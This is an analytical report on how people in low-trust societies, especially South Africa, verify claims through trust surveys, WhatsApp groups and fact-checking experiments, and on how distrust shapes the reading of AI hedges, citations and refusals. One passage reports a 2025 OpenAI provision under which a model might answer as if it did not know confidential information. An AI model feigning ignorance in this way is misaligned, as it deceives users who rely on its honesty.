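# How people in low-trust societies verify claims, and what that means for AI honesty signals

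## What low trust is, and how it changes the reading of a signal

A low-trust society is one where most people think it unwise to rely on strangers, public bodies, or both. South Africa fits this description, and Kenya, Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Ghana fit it to varying degrees. People there still have to decide whether a job advert is genuine or a health warning is true. In this report, verification means anything a person does to find out whether a claim is true, such as asking a cousin who works at the clinic or opening the source.

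Some claims now come from AI systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The developers want readers to be able to tell how far to believe an answer, so the systems may express doubt, link to a source or refuse to answer. Whether readers take these signals as intended depends a lot on what they already think of the speaker. Few researchers have tested this on people with good reason to be suspicious.

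### Two kinds of trust, and a baseline

Generalised trust is the belief that most people can be trusted. Newton and Zmerli, in *Three forms of trust and their association*, stress that it extends to strangers who are socially unlike oneself. They contrast it with particular trust, which is trust in specific people or groups, such as relatives or fellow church members. A person can have a great deal of particular trust and almost no generalised trust.

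Pollsters measure generalised trust with a question that Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann first put to Germans in 1948 and that the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, has used since 1981. Respondents choose between saying that most people can be trusted and saying that one needs to be very careful in dealing with people, and a country's score is the share who choose the first answer. The question is weak because some respondents take "most people" to mean strangers and others take it to mean their own neighbours. In 2011, Jan Delhey, Kenneth Newton and Christian Welzel compared answers to this question with answers to later survey items that ask separately about familiar groups (family, neighbours and acquaintances) and outsiders (people met for the first time, people of another religion and people of another nationality). In some countries, answers to the classic question followed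 trust in familiar groups much more closely than elsewhere, so the standard score overstated how far people there trusted outsiders.

Institutional trust is trust in bodies such as government, police, courts and the news media. Kwak and Slomczynski, in *Measuring Public Opinion Toward Trust in Political Institutions*, treat it as a belief about how a society's basic institutions will act. Interviewers usually name one institution at a time and ask people to rate their trust in it on a scale. Afrobarometer, the main pollster of African opinion, uses a scale from "not at all" to "a lot". Researchers often average the answers into one index, which is convenient but hides a lot of detail, since someone may trust the courts and fear the police.

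A country can have low trust in strangers but high confidence in its government, or the reverse. In the World Values Survey's most recent full wave, roughly one in twenty respondents in the Philippines and Indonesia said that most people can be trusted, while large majorities expressed confidence in their government. In Britain and Australia, nearly half trusted most people, but a third or fewer were confident in the government. South Africa scored low on both. The two measures can differ because people judge strangers by their dealings in markets, taxis and queues, and by what happens to those who cheat, whereas they judge the government by jobs, prices, scandals and whether their own party won. In some countries, respondents may also praise the government because they are unsure who is asking.

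A trust baseline is narrower than either. It is how much a person or population trusts a particular kind of source before hearing its claims. The same woman may have different baselines for the police spokesman, a radio station in her own language and a chatbot, and nobody can infer her baseline for the chatbot from a national trust score.

### What the developers intend

An honesty signal is a feature of an AI answer meant to show how much to believe it. The three discussed here are expressions of uncertainty, citations and refusals. Expressions of uncertainty include hedges, which express doubt (such as "I think" or "possibly"), and strengtheners, which express certainty (such as "it is definitely").

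Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude that describes the character and conduct it wants from the model. In the version released in January 2026, the company asks Claude to convey exactly as much confidence as it has and to admit what it does not know. Claude should follow the evidence even where official scientific or government bodies disagree, which might reassure readers who distrust officials, if they know about it. Anthropic also wants Claude to refuse openly. Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but it should not give a deliberately weakened answer while pretending to do its best, and it should make clear what it will not help with so that people can look elsewhere.

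OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. The current version dates from 29 October 2026 and has five values at its base, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the five is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, in the summary given by Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI had set out its reasoning about doubt at length a year earlier, in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). The rule of thumb there was that a model should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The greater the doubt and the costlier a mistake, the more explicit the wording. OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes, from best to worst:

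confident right answer > hedged right answer > no answer > hedged wrong answer > confident wrong answer

A hedge makes a right answer less useful and a wrong answer less harmful only if readers believe a claim less when it is hedged. OpenAI preferred everyday hedges such as "I'm not sure" and "It might be", and told its models to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asked for them.

The 2025 text was brief about citations. It said models should fairly describe the significant views on a disputed topic, especially those backed by reliable sources, and cite "when appropriate". A citation of this kind tells readers where a claim came from and lets them look at the source themselves.

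OpenAI also told its models never to avoid a topic merely because it was sensitive, since refusing to discuss a polarising event "is itself a form of agenda". An earlier revision, in September 2025, had moved the models from flat refusal to what OpenAI calls safe completion, which it expected to make responses near a safety boundary more helpful and more transparent, according to its *Model Release Notes*. But the October 2025 text also contained an exception that would worry a suspicious reader. Where a straight answer would reveal confidential or dangerous information, the model was to answer as if it did not know. OpenAI expected such cases to be extremely rare in normal use, but in those cases a model might, by design, say "I'm not aware of any" when it was.

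How much of the 2025 detail still holds is a matter of judgement. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) finds the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. But KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules, so the recommended phrases are better evidence of what the company was aiming for than of its current rules.

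Models also do not always behave as their developers intend. OpenAI concedes, in a statement quoted by KIberblick, that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". It measured compliance at 72% for GPT-4o, an older model, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover the entire Spec, including tone and personality, so they are weak evidence about hedging in particular.

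### Calibration

For a hedge to deserve belief, the confidence behind it has to match the facts. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. Take a hundred answers that a system gives as 80% sure. If eighty turn out right, the system is calibrated at that level; if only sixty do, it is overconfident. In the notation of Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a review of how people and machines express doubt, a model with prediction *ŷ* and confidence *p̂* is calibrated when

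p(y = ŷ | p̂) = p̂

which is to say that, among all the answers given with confidence *p̂*, the share that are right is also *p̂*.

A signal can be calibrated without being useful. If a system is right 70% of the time and labels every answer "70% sure", it is perfectly calibrated, but the labels don't help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones.

Checking whether stated confidence matches accuracy is harder still when the confidence is expressed in words instead of numbers. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They also tested five commercial language models and found calibration errors of up to 44%. In some settings the models' hedges and strengtheners tracked correctness perfectly, and in others the relationship was reversed. The models are from 2025 or before, so the sizes of the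 errors are dated, but the spread in what people understand by "possible" does not depend on the model.

### One hedge, two readers

Trust changes what a hedge conveys even when the wording is clear and the reader knows exactly how speakers use it. The rates in the arithmetic below are invented.

Suppose there are two types of speaker, and both give right answers 70% of the time. An honest speaker hedges 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. A self-protective speaker hedges half of all answers, right or wrong, to avoid blame. The second type is familiar from ordinary life. Ulmer and colleagues review research showing that people hedge to be polite, to defer to someone of higher status, and to avoid the social consequences of being wrong.

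A reader who is 90% sure that a speaker is honest should expect 900 of every 1,000 answers to come from honest speakers and 100 from self-protective ones. The honest speakers hedge 63 of their 630 right answers and 216 of their 270 wrong ones. The self-protective speakers hedge 35 of their 70 right answers and 15 of their 30 wrong ones. Of the 329 hedged answers, 98 (about 30%) are right, compared with 602 (about 90%) of the 671 plain answers, so this reader should believe a plain answer and doubt a hedged one.

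A reader who is only 30% sure of the speaker's honesty should expect 300 of 1,000 answers to come from honest speakers and 700 from self-protective ones. Of the 443 hedged answers, 266 (60%) are right, compared with 434 (78%) of the 557 plain ones. The gap has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 18. By the standard measure from information theory, knowing whether an answer is hedged gives the trusting reader about 0.27 bits of information on whether it is right, and the distrustful reader about 0.03, a tenth as much.

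If the speaker is in fact honest, hedged answers are right 23% of the time and plain ones 91%. Distrust therefore leads this reader to believe the plain answers too little and the hedged ones far too much, because the hedge looks like a habit rather than a warning. A reader who acts on anything better than even odds would act on both kinds of answer, while one who requires 80% would act on neither. In both cases the hedge does not influence what the user does, so it fails OpenAI's own test.

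The most important assumption behind this result is that the distrust is about motive. Both speakers are equally competent, and the reader knows it. Two variations show how much the result depends on this assumption.

| What the reader thinks | Belief in a hedged answer | Belief in a plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% sure the speaker is honest | 30% | 90% |
| 30% sure; otherwise the speaker hedges half of everything | 60% | 78% |
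| 30% sure; otherwise the speaker never hedges | 23% | 75% |
| 90% sure the speaker is honest, but answers are right only half the time | 15% | 79% |

The reader in the last row doubts the speaker's competence and so believes both plain and hedged answers less, but the gap between them stays the same. The reader in the third row fears a swindler who always sounds certain. This reader treats a hedge as excellent evidence of honesty and gives it full weight, but gives a plain answer somewhat less. The effect of distrust on a hedge therefore depends on the kind of dishonesty people have learned to expect, and a general trust score cannot show whether they expect evasive officials or confident fraudsters.

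The example also assumes that the reader combines the evidence without error and hears only one answer, with no chance to learn whether it was right. Over many answers, a distrustful reader could learn which sort of speaker this is. Ulmer and colleagues point to experiments in which confident speakers were persuasive at first but lost credibility once they proved wrong, while speakers who had hedged kept more of it. But readers can learn this way only if they verify the answers.

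### Does distrust make people better judges?

The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi argued that living among unreliable sources makes people worse at judging whom to trust, because over the years distrust deprives them of practice. People who trust strangers find out whether the trust was deserved and get better at reading the signs. Those who refuse to deal with strangers avoid being cheated, but they never learn which strangers would have been honest, so they see no evidence against their distrust.

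Yamagishi and colleagues found some evidence for this in the 1990s. In their studies, Japanese participants high in generalised trust lowered their opinion of a stranger more sharply when they learned something discreditable about the stranger. After a group discussion, high trusters were also better at guessing which members would cooperate in a game where cheating was profitable. These findings don't fit well with the idea that trusting people are simply gullible. The cause could run either way, though, since people who read others well can trust them at less risk, a possibility Yamagishi took seriously. The findings also may not apply where strangers cheat more often and wariness is reasonable, because the Japanese participants may have had less reason to be wary of strangers and more to lose by it.

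In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people have good defences against being misled. Communication could not have evolved without some defences, because speakers would have exploited listeners who believed everything until listening was no longer worthwhile. Listeners compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the arguments for it, and keep track of who has been competent and who has something to gain. Without good cues, they lean towards rejecting the claim. Mercier cites the poor record of propaganda and advertising as evidence, and thinks people err more often by dismissing good information than by accepting bad information. He had earlier studied this capacity with Dan Sperber and others, under the name epistemic vigilance.

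Yamagishi and Mercier would both expect a distrustful population to reject many true claims, but they disagree about discernment, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Yamagishi would expect it to be weaker where people have long avoided strangers. On Mercier's account, people everywhere have the same underlying capacity for it, so distrustful people should respond well once they have cues worth using. AI poses some difficulty for Mercier's view. Ulmer and colleagues argue that the usual defences work less well against a machine, because users can assess its response but not the reasoning or intention behind it.

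### Three rival predictions

If distrust works as it does on the second reader in the example, people will discount every signal. A hedge will barely lower their belief, a citation will barely raise it, and they will see a refusal much as they see an official declining to comment. Researchers would find that adding a signal to an answer changes people's responses only slightly, and the change should be smallest among the least trusting. Yamagishi's argument and the arithmetic both lead to this prediction, provided that the suspicion is about motive.

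Distrust might instead make people check more. A reader has to take a hedge on the speaker's word, but can open a citation and see whether the page supports the claim, whatever the speaker's motives. As trust falls, checkable signals would then become more valuable and unsupported assurances less so. This prediction fits Mercier's view of people better. It holds only if readers have the mobile data and time to check, can read a second language where the source requires it, and trust whoever published the page. A link to a government website may not help a person who distrusts the government. The prediction would fail if distrustful people opened no more links than others did, or if links persuaded them equally well whether or not the linked pages were relevant.

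The remaining possibility is that people who distrust institutions turn to AI because it is an outsider. A foreign chatbot has no family ties to officials and takes no bribes, so people might initially trust it more than the local newspaper or clinic. Pollsters find more trust in AI in many emerging economies than in rich ones, though that alone does not show that distrust of institutions is the reason. If it is, people who trust institutions less should trust AI more than others in the same country do. The main danger would then be overreliance (relying on wrong answers) rather than underreliance (rejecting right ones). Signals that tie the chatbot to these institutions, such as citing a ministry or refusing to discuss the president, could do harm by making it seem less like an outsider.

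These predictions conflict for a single person reading a single signal, but they may each hold for different people in the same population. Someone low in generalised trust may discount a machine's hedge as readily as a stranger's, while a neighbour who distrusts only the state may see the same machine as an ally. A study that records a single trust score for each participant would average these two reactions together.

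## How people in South Africa decide whether a claim is true

South Africans trust some institutions a great deal and others hardly at all. The newest detailed figures come from Afrobarometer, which interviewed a nationally representative sample of 1,600 adults between 28 June and 19 July 2025. The margin of error is 2.5 percentage points (*South Africa Round 10 summary of results*, 2026). Afrobarometer's *Withdrawing from democracy* covers trust in the army and the public broadcaster, the SABC. The Institute for Justice and Reconciliation, a Cape Town organisation, interviewed 2,006 people in 2025 and published their opinions of their leaders (IJR, 2025).

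The Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC), a public research body, runs the South African Social Attitudes Survey, which usually interviews around 3,000 people. Mapenzauswa (2025) reported the survey's latest figure for trust in the police in *Trust in the police at an all-time low, report shows*. Ramushwana (2026) covered a study of voters by the HSRC and the electoral commission in *Survey finds corruption, unemployment undermine public trust*. The Digital News Report, a yearly online poll, covers the news media, and its South African findings appear in Reuters Institute's *South Africa* (2026).

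| What respondents said | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| They trust the public broadcaster | 72% | Afrobarometer, mid-2025 |
| They trust the army | 68% | Afrobarometer, mid-2025 |
| They trust the news overall | 50% | Reuters Institute, 2026 |
| They trust democracy | 36% | HSRC and electoral commission, published March 2026 |
| They trust the police | just over 20% | HSRC, published July 2025 |
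| National leaders are untrustworthy | almost 80% | IJR, 2025 |

The broadcaster and the army scored highest of the 12 public institutions Afrobarometer asked about. The pollsters worded their questions differently, so small gaps between rows mean little, but this is unlikely to explain the fifty-point gap between the broadcaster and the police.

Distrust of politicians extends to those out of power. In Afrobarometer's 2022 survey of 1,582 people, 75% had no trust in the ruling party and 72% had none in the opposition parties, according to Polity's *South Africans have lost trust in the police, in parliament* (2025). Trust in local councils has also fallen since 2011, according to Afrobarometer's *Ahead of municipal elections South Africans vent frustration with local government* (2026). In Afrobarometer's *South Africans see corruption as a national priority*, 73% said most or all officials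 in the president's office were corrupt, and 68% said the same of the police. In the same survey, 83% thought ordinary people risk retaliation for reporting corruption. That risk gives people a good reason to share doubts only with those they know.

The news media have kept more of the public's trust. Trust in the news has fallen from 61% in 2022 to 50%, but it is still well above the 37% average across the 48 markets in the Digital News Report. Some outlets are trusted more than the news in general. According to Bizcommunity's *News24 tops trust rankings among South African news brands for 8th year* (2026), 80% trusted the website News24 and 80% trusted the television channel eNCA. The sample was just over 2,000 English-speaking people who follow news online. They are richer, younger, better educated and more urban than the country as a whole, so these figures miss many people who rely on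 radio in isiZulu or Sesotho.

Suspicion of officials may help journalists. In Afrobarometer's *Democracy on shaky ground in South Africa*, 76% of respondents wanted the media to keep investigating the government's mistakes and corruption, and 61% thought the media were free to do so.

These polls are about institutions. For generalised trust, the best guide is still the World Values Survey, where South Africa's score is low.

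### Reasons for distrust

South Africans had reason to doubt official information long before they had mobile phones. Under apartheid, the system of white minority rule that ended in 1994, the government controlled the SABC's news and silenced critical newspapers. In 1976 it secretly used public money to launch its own paper, *The Citizen*, and journalists exposed the scheme two years later. *Engaging and disengaging with political disinformation on WhatsApp* (Wasserman and Madrid-Morales, 2025) suggests that people's readiness to trust and share rumours comes partly from periods when they did not believe official channels and partly from a strong oral culture.

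Democratic governments have misled people too. Thabo Mbeki, president from 1999 to 2008, publicly questioned whether HIV causes AIDS, and his government was slow to provide antiretroviral drugs in public clinics. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that the delay had caused more than 330,000 deaths. Patients in those years were better informed if they disbelieved the health minister.

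But distrust did not reliably lead people to the truth. The anthropologist Didier Fassin, who did fieldwork among people with AIDS in South Africa, argued in *When Bodies Remember* (2007) that their suspicions made sense given what they had lived through. In 1998, scientists had told the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which investigated apartheid-era abuses, that the old army's biological weapons programme had looked for ways to make Black people infertile. Someone who remembered that testimony could reasonably be wary of a new drug from foreign companies, so the history that justified doubting the minister could also turn people against the treatment.

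While Jacob Zuma was president, from 2009 to 2018, the Guptas, a business family, gained influence over cabinet appointments and state contracts. South Africans call this state capture. In 2016 Zuma's allies hired Bell Pottinger, a British public relations firm, to deflect accusations of it. Wasserman and Madrid-Morales recount that the firm's online campaign stirred up racial anger with talk of "white monopoly capital".

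Polity reports that in 2025 a police general, Nhlanhla Mkhwanazi, accused the police minister and others of obstructing his investigation of political killings because they had links to organised crime. President Cyril Ramaphosa placed the minister on leave and appointed a judicial commission. At a briefing co-hosted by the University of Pretoria's Centre for Human Rights, one speaker argued that the state loses credibility when its own law enforcers need investigating.

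However, an institution's past abuses don't determine whether people trust it now. In the 1980s the apartheid army terrorised Black townships, yet 68% of South Africans now trust the army, more than trust almost any other institution. Trust is highest among white respondents, at 83%, but they are too small a minority to account for the overall figure. Trust in the army can also change quickly, as only 49% of South Africans trusted it in 2021.

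### Judging the sender

Many of the claims South Africans have to judge reach them on WhatsApp. *Understanding the fake news about South Africa's elections* (Dionne and Liu, 2024) gives an estimate that 96% of South Africans use it. That figure can only apply to people who are online, because the Reuters Institute puts internet penetration at 78%. WhatsApp messages usually come from someone the reader knows, and many people judge a message by who sent it.

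On the Cape Flats, a large and mostly poor part of Cape Town, researchers asked residents about health messages they had received on WhatsApp and presented them with fictional ones. Reach Alliance's *When Health information travels* reports that trusted relationships, credible evidence and personal experience shaped whether residents accepted a message and passed it on. The researchers also considered how messages lose detail or change meaning as people retell them, which means that a message from a trusted cousin may still be wrong. The study reached people in underserved communities, whom online polls tend to miss, but it left out those who don't use WhatsApp and relied on what people said about their own behaviour.

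Younger people may trust a message less because a relative sent it. In August 2022, Wasserman and Madrid-Morales held focus groups with 38 students at four South African universities. The students had come across false stories mainly through family, and much less through friends. One student at the University of KwaZulu-Natal had blocked relatives who forwarded alarming messages, and phoned them when necessary. A student in Cape Town had tried to correct older relatives, but gave up to avoid a fight after being told that young people know nothing.

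Most of the students said they would ignore a doubtful message, which fits poorly with the prediction that distrust makes people check more. They were suspicious and thought of themselves as skilled users of information, but they often dropped the matter once they were suspicious. Ignoring a message takes no effort, whereas checking it takes time and correcting a relative may cause a quarrel. But students who ignore doubtful messages will also miss some true claims, as both Yamagishi and Mercier would expect.

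The students do not represent older or less educated people. They tended to blame older people for spreading falsehoods, but Wasserman and Madrid-Morales consider the evidence for this to be patchy outside the United States.

### Asking the group

People who can't judge a claim alone often ask the group where it appeared. *Dis/Misinformation, WhatsApp Groups, and Informal Fact-Checking Practices* (Mare and Munoriyarwa, 2025) is based on a year of observing nine WhatsApp groups in Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe, and on interviews with 50 administrators and members. The most popular way to check a claim was for several members to pool what they knew. Most groups also had a go-to person who handled questions such as "How legit is it?", usually someone with journalistic skills, media contacts and uncapped Wi-Fi. Some members also passed on verdicts from professional fact-checkers.

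Most of the groups had 256 members, so one person with Wi-Fi could spare many others the cost of looking something up. Few of these volunteers consulted professional fact-checkers. They relied on mainstream news, officials' statements and social media figures they trusted.

People were less willing to correct those they were close to. Football fans and former classmates could argue without much harm. In family and church groups, members often kept quiet or wrote privately to the sender, because a public correction could damage a relationship. They were more willing to speak up when a rumour concerned health or a natural disaster, because people could die if nobody corrected it.

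Mare and Munoriyarwa observed only three groups in South Africa, made up of churchgoers, football fans and academics. All three had administrators who were willing to admit researchers. Of the 50 people interviewed across the study's three countries, 35 were men. The findings about family groups, where correction seems hardest, come from interviews rather than observation.

Political groups can treat a correction as an attack. For *AI-Driven Disinformation and Political Influence on WhatsApp in South Africa's 2024 Elections*, Gondwe (2025) collected 22,384 messages from 47 politically active WhatsApp groups between February and June 2024. Members treated messages from administrators and respected figures as credible whether or not they were accurate. When someone posted a fact-check, others often dismissed it as propaganda or foreign meddling. One popular video, an AI-generated fake, showed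 Donald Trump endorsing uMkhonto weSizwe, Zuma's new party. The party's supporters celebrated it as a diplomatic breakthrough.

Members of these groups also appear to have treated repetition as proof. Gondwe concludes that people who saw a message in five groups were more likely to believe it. This is an inference, because the data are messages, not measurements of belief. The spread of the Trump video shows why such reasoning would mislead. Gondwe traced it from one large group into five others through three people who belonged to more than one group. A member who saw it in all six might count six confirmations when there was only one source.

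Asking a group works better when its members have separate sources and can disagree without being punished. The political groups met neither condition very well. They are an extreme case, though, because Gondwe chose groups for their political activity, and most South Africans' church or school groups may be very different.

### Comparing outlets and looking for marks

People can also check a claim by seeing whether a known news outlet has carried it. Madrid-Morales, Wasserman and colleagues (2021), in *Motivations for Sharing Misinformation*, studied this and other habits in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Between August 2019 and January 2020, they held 12 focus groups with 94 university students, with one undergraduate and one postgraduate group in each country. Moderators showed every group a tweet about plastic rice from China and a Facebook post about phone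 radiation, both based on real hoaxes. They then showed a false political story from the group's own country.

Students in all six countries said they often met false information, above all on WhatsApp and Facebook. They checked suspicious stories against established outlets, such as the *Mail & Guardian* in South Africa or the BBC. No single outlet had everyone's trust, but few students rejected the news media as a whole. Very few named a government-controlled television station as their preferred source, whereas 72% of Afrobarometer's national sample trusted the SABC. These results are hard to compare because the groups were small and made up of students, and people can trust a broadcaster without preferring it.

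In 2020, the fact-checking organisation Africa Check and the Africa Centre for Evidence published a study that found a similar preference for the press. Respondents trusted messages from established media more than messages from government sources such as a health ministry, according to *Fact-Checking on WhatsApp in Africa* (Clifford, 2025).

South African students also went straight to the organisation a message was about. One student's mother sent them an advert for internships at Capitec, a bank. The student noticed the email address was wrong, found no such internships at Capitec, and told her it was a scam. Another checked times for load shedding, South Africa's scheduled power cuts, on the official website. A student in Cape Town, however, complained that a Google search gives many different answers and leaves the reader unsure which is true.

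Readers without time for this look for signs of authenticity. The plastic-rice tweet carried a blue tick, which then meant Twitter had verified the account holder's identity. A large majority of students called the tweet an obvious fake, but some thought the tick meant the story might be true, and a few of them would have shared it immediately. Others wanted to investigate. Students also looked at follower numbers, likes, excessive punctuation, page layout and editing. Madrid-Morales and colleagues found that students often used such cues in every country they studied except Zambia and Zimbabwe.

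Marks like these are easy to misread and often easy to forge. The tick showed who was posting, but some students used it to judge a claim about rice. Twitter, now called X, has since sold the tick to subscribers, so checking for it is less reliable than it was in 2019. Among the messages that Gondwe flagged as false or misleading, 27% imitated journalism, with datelines and news-agency-style headlines, and a reader who looks only for poor editing will miss the well-made ones.

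The focus groups left out people without a university education, older adults, and anyone uncomfortable speaking English. Most participants (69%) studied social sciences, which may have given them more practice at discussing sources. Participants also said what they would do while other students and a moderator were listening, a setting where careful checking is the respectable answer.

### Waiting, and forwarding just in case

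Some of the students preferred to wait until a story appeared elsewhere. Three undergraduates in Zambia argued about whether to wait when they discussed the plastic rice story. One wanted to see it on the BBC or Al Jazeera before believing it. Another replied that people might die in the meantime, and that a false warning "will harm no one".

The second student's reasoning can be written as a rule. If *p* is the chance that a warning is true, *B* the benefit of passing on a true warning and *C* the cost of passing on a false one, then sharing is worthwhile when

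*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If *C* is zero, any warning with the slightest chance of being true is worth sharing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance is 2% and the benefit is 100 units, so the left side is 2. If a false warning causes 1 unit of needless worry, the right side is 0.98 and the warning is still worth sharing. If it causes 5 units, the right side is 4.9 and the warning is not worth sharing. So the two students could have agreed about whether the story was true and disagreed only about how much harm a false alarm would do.

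False alarms can do harm. Wasserman and Madrid-Morales interviewed a student who had heard in Pretoria that the government had dug a million graves, and that people were refusing COVID-19 vaccines because they thought the vaccines would fill the graves. Checking the news would not have easily dispelled this rumour, because it grew out of something a provincial health official had said. In July 2020 he spoke of preparing some 1.5 million graves, and his department then had to explain that the figure referred to cemetery capacity.

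Madrid-Morales and colleagues call the motive behind such warnings civic duty, and they found it was strongest for stories about health, food, scams and terrorism. The other main motive they found was fun. Students in several countries would have shared the false political story to mock a politician, and a Zimbabwean postgraduate saw no need to verify something forwarded as a joke. A forwarded message is therefore poor evidence that the sender believes it. South African and Kenyan students had little interest in politics and mostly would not have shared the political story.

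People may also forward a claim to find out what others think of it. Some students would have shared the political story to start a debate, and Mare and Munoriyarwa saw members ask their groups whether a claim was true. Neither study measured how often people forward messages for this reason. The question can get lost when the claim is forwarded again, for example if a woman sends her sister a rumour and asks in a separate message whether it is true, and the sister forwards only the rumour.

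### Why a link costs more than a message

The price of mobile data affects which of these methods people can use. Operators in South Africa and elsewhere sell bundles that cover only WhatsApp or a few social media apps, for much less than general internet data. A user with such a bundle can receive text, pictures and voice notes at little or no extra cost. But tapping a link in a message opens a website outside WhatsApp, and the operator counts that traffic as general data. If the user has none left, the page may not load.

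WhatsApp often shows a link with a preview of the page's title and a small picture. Because the preview is sent inside the message, someone with a WhatsApp-only bundle can read the headline and the site's name but not the article. They can read a screenshot of a false story in full at the bundle's cheap rate, but it gives them no source to open.

Dionne and Liu describe having to leave WhatsApp and pay for more data as a major barrier to checking claims. The barrier is highest for people with the least money. In 2019, South Africa's Competition Commission found that people who buy data in small amounts pay more per megabyte than those who can afford large bundles. Mare and Munoriyarwa, who interviewed people over WhatsApp, offered to buy data for participants who had run out.

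Some readers who seem gullible may therefore be choosing the cheapest way to check a claim when they ask the group, trust a knowledgeable friend or wait for the evening news. Africa Check works around the cost by sending its findings as short WhatsApp voice notes, a format that a six-month South African experiment later tested. However, few studies separate cost from trust as reasons for not checking. A student who leaves a link unopened may distrust the source, lack mobile data or be uninterested.

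### "Forwarded many times"

WhatsApp has its own signal that a message may need checking. When a message has passed through a chain of at least five forwards, the app labels it "Forwarded many times" and lets users forward it to only one chat at a time. The label is based only on how the message spread, so it can appear on an accurate flood warning as well as a false rumour.

Some South Africans take the label to mean that a message is "important", according to Joburg ETC's *WhatsApp Fake News in South Africa* (2025), a guide for general readers. The guide cites no study or survey for this and doesn't estimate how many people make the mistake, so the claim is anecdotal at best.

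The misreading is still plausible. Earlier BBC research in Kenya and Nigeria, which Madrid-Morales and colleagues discuss, suggested that users may take a message's popularity as a sign that it is true. People who treat repetition across groups as confirmation could easily read the label the same way. They might also reason that so many others would not have forwarded something trivial.

Others read the label as WhatsApp intended. One Cape Town student in the 2022 focus groups ignored messages that had visibly been forwarded or screenshotted many times, because the student saw a long chain as a reason for doubt. An experiment could show people the same message with and without the label and compare how far they believe it. It would need to look at individuals as well as the average, because if the label made some readers believe the message more and others less, the effects could cancel out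 and the label would appear to have no effect.

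## Six months of fact-checks over WhatsApp: a South African experiment

Interviews and focus groups show how people say they check claims, but not whether receiving regular fact-checks changes what they believe or do. Bowles, Croke and colleagues tested this in South Africa in *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-checks* (2024). With Africa Check, they sent fact-checks over WhatsApp to randomly chosen participants for six months, then compared these participants with others who had received none.

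Africa Check, a non-profit organisation, has examined claims by public figures and popular social media posts since 2012. It also makes a podcast, *What's Crap on WhatsApp?*, in which two hosts discuss three viral claims and how Africa Check investigated them. One script covered a party leader's claim that foreigners controlled 70% of the informal economy. Africa Check traced the figure to a small marketing survey about who owned informal shops, and cited an analysis in which people from abroad made up about 20% of informal workers.

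### Recruitment, versions and payments

Between October 2020 and September 2021, the researchers advertised on Facebook for adults in South Africa who understood English and used WhatsApp. They aimed the adverts at people who did not already follow Africa Check's page. Of the 11,672 people who completed the first survey, they dropped 1,328 for careless or rushed answers and 1,397 for not adding Africa Check's number to their contacts. That left 8,947 people, with an average age of 28. Three-quarters lived in towns and cities, and 89% had secondary education. The contact requirement probably removed some of the most suspicious people, since anyone who thought Africa Check was a front for the government could decline to add the number.

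The researchers randomly assigned about a quarter of these people to a control group, which received no fact-checks. Everyone else was due the same three fact-checks every two weeks, or roughly forty in all, in one of four versions:

- a text message with a one-sentence verdict on each claim and a link to the full article
- the usual podcast, lasting six to eight minutes
- a podcast cut to four to six minutes
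- an empathetic podcast, in which the hosts also acknowledged that fear and concern for family can lead people to believe false claims.

The podcast groups also received short written summaries, without links, so the experiment does not cleanly compare reading with listening.

Every four weeks, participants could take a six-question quiz for R10 of mobile airtime (about $0.62), and they earned another R10 if they got at least four answers right. The quiz was about the fact-checks for 83% of the people assigned to receive them. The other 17% and the whole control group answered questions about popular culture for the same money. The payments gave people quizzed on the fact-checks a reason to study them, but the quizzes did not teach them the facts, because participants never learned which of their answers were right. Those who finished the study earned R155 on average.

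About half of participants (4,541) completed the final survey. Dropout was similar across the groups, so it should not have distorted comparisons between them much. But the people who stayed were unusual in being willing to answer surveys for six months for less than $10.

### What changed

The final survey included six questions about recent fact-checks. Participants also rated four new stories, two true and two false, on a five-point scale from "not at all likely" to "very likely" to be true. Africa Check had not covered any of the four. Other questions were about trust, sharing, verification, COVID-19 and the government.

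The researchers combined related answers into indexes and measured effects in standard deviations, which reflect how much answers vary within the control group. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.4 standard deviations moves an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 66th, and a gain of 0.06 moves them to about the 52nd.

The table compares participants who received quizzes about the fact-checks with the control group. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors Bowles and colleagues report.

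| Outcome | All four versions | Text messages only |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the checked claims | +0.41 (0.34 to 0.48) | +0.34 (0.21 to 0.46) |
| Discernment of new claims | +0.06 (−0.01 to 0.13) | +0.12 (0.00 to 0.24) |
| Doubt about conspiracy theories | +0.10 (0.04 to 0.17) | +0.11 (−0.01 to 0.22) |
| Trust in social media other than WhatsApp | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.02) | −0.15 (−0.27 to −0.04) |
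| Sharing of social media content | −0.03 (−0.09 to 0.04) | −0.10 (−0.21 to 0.01) |
| How often people verify | −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.03) | −0.13 (−0.25 to 0.00) |
| COVID-19 beliefs and precautions | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.07) | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) |
| Favourable views of the government | +0.06 (−0.01 to 0.13) | +0.07 (−0.05 to 0.19) |

People clearly learned the content, answering about half of the questions on recent fact-checks correctly, compared with 40% in the control group. The effect on new claims was about a seventh as large and much less certain. Bowles and colleagues call it statistically significant based on a one-sided test (p = 0.048), which they used because they had predicted the effect's direction in advance. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10. The result for conspiracy theories, such as the idea that COVID-19 vaccines contain microchips, is stronger, but they had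 not preregistered that measure.

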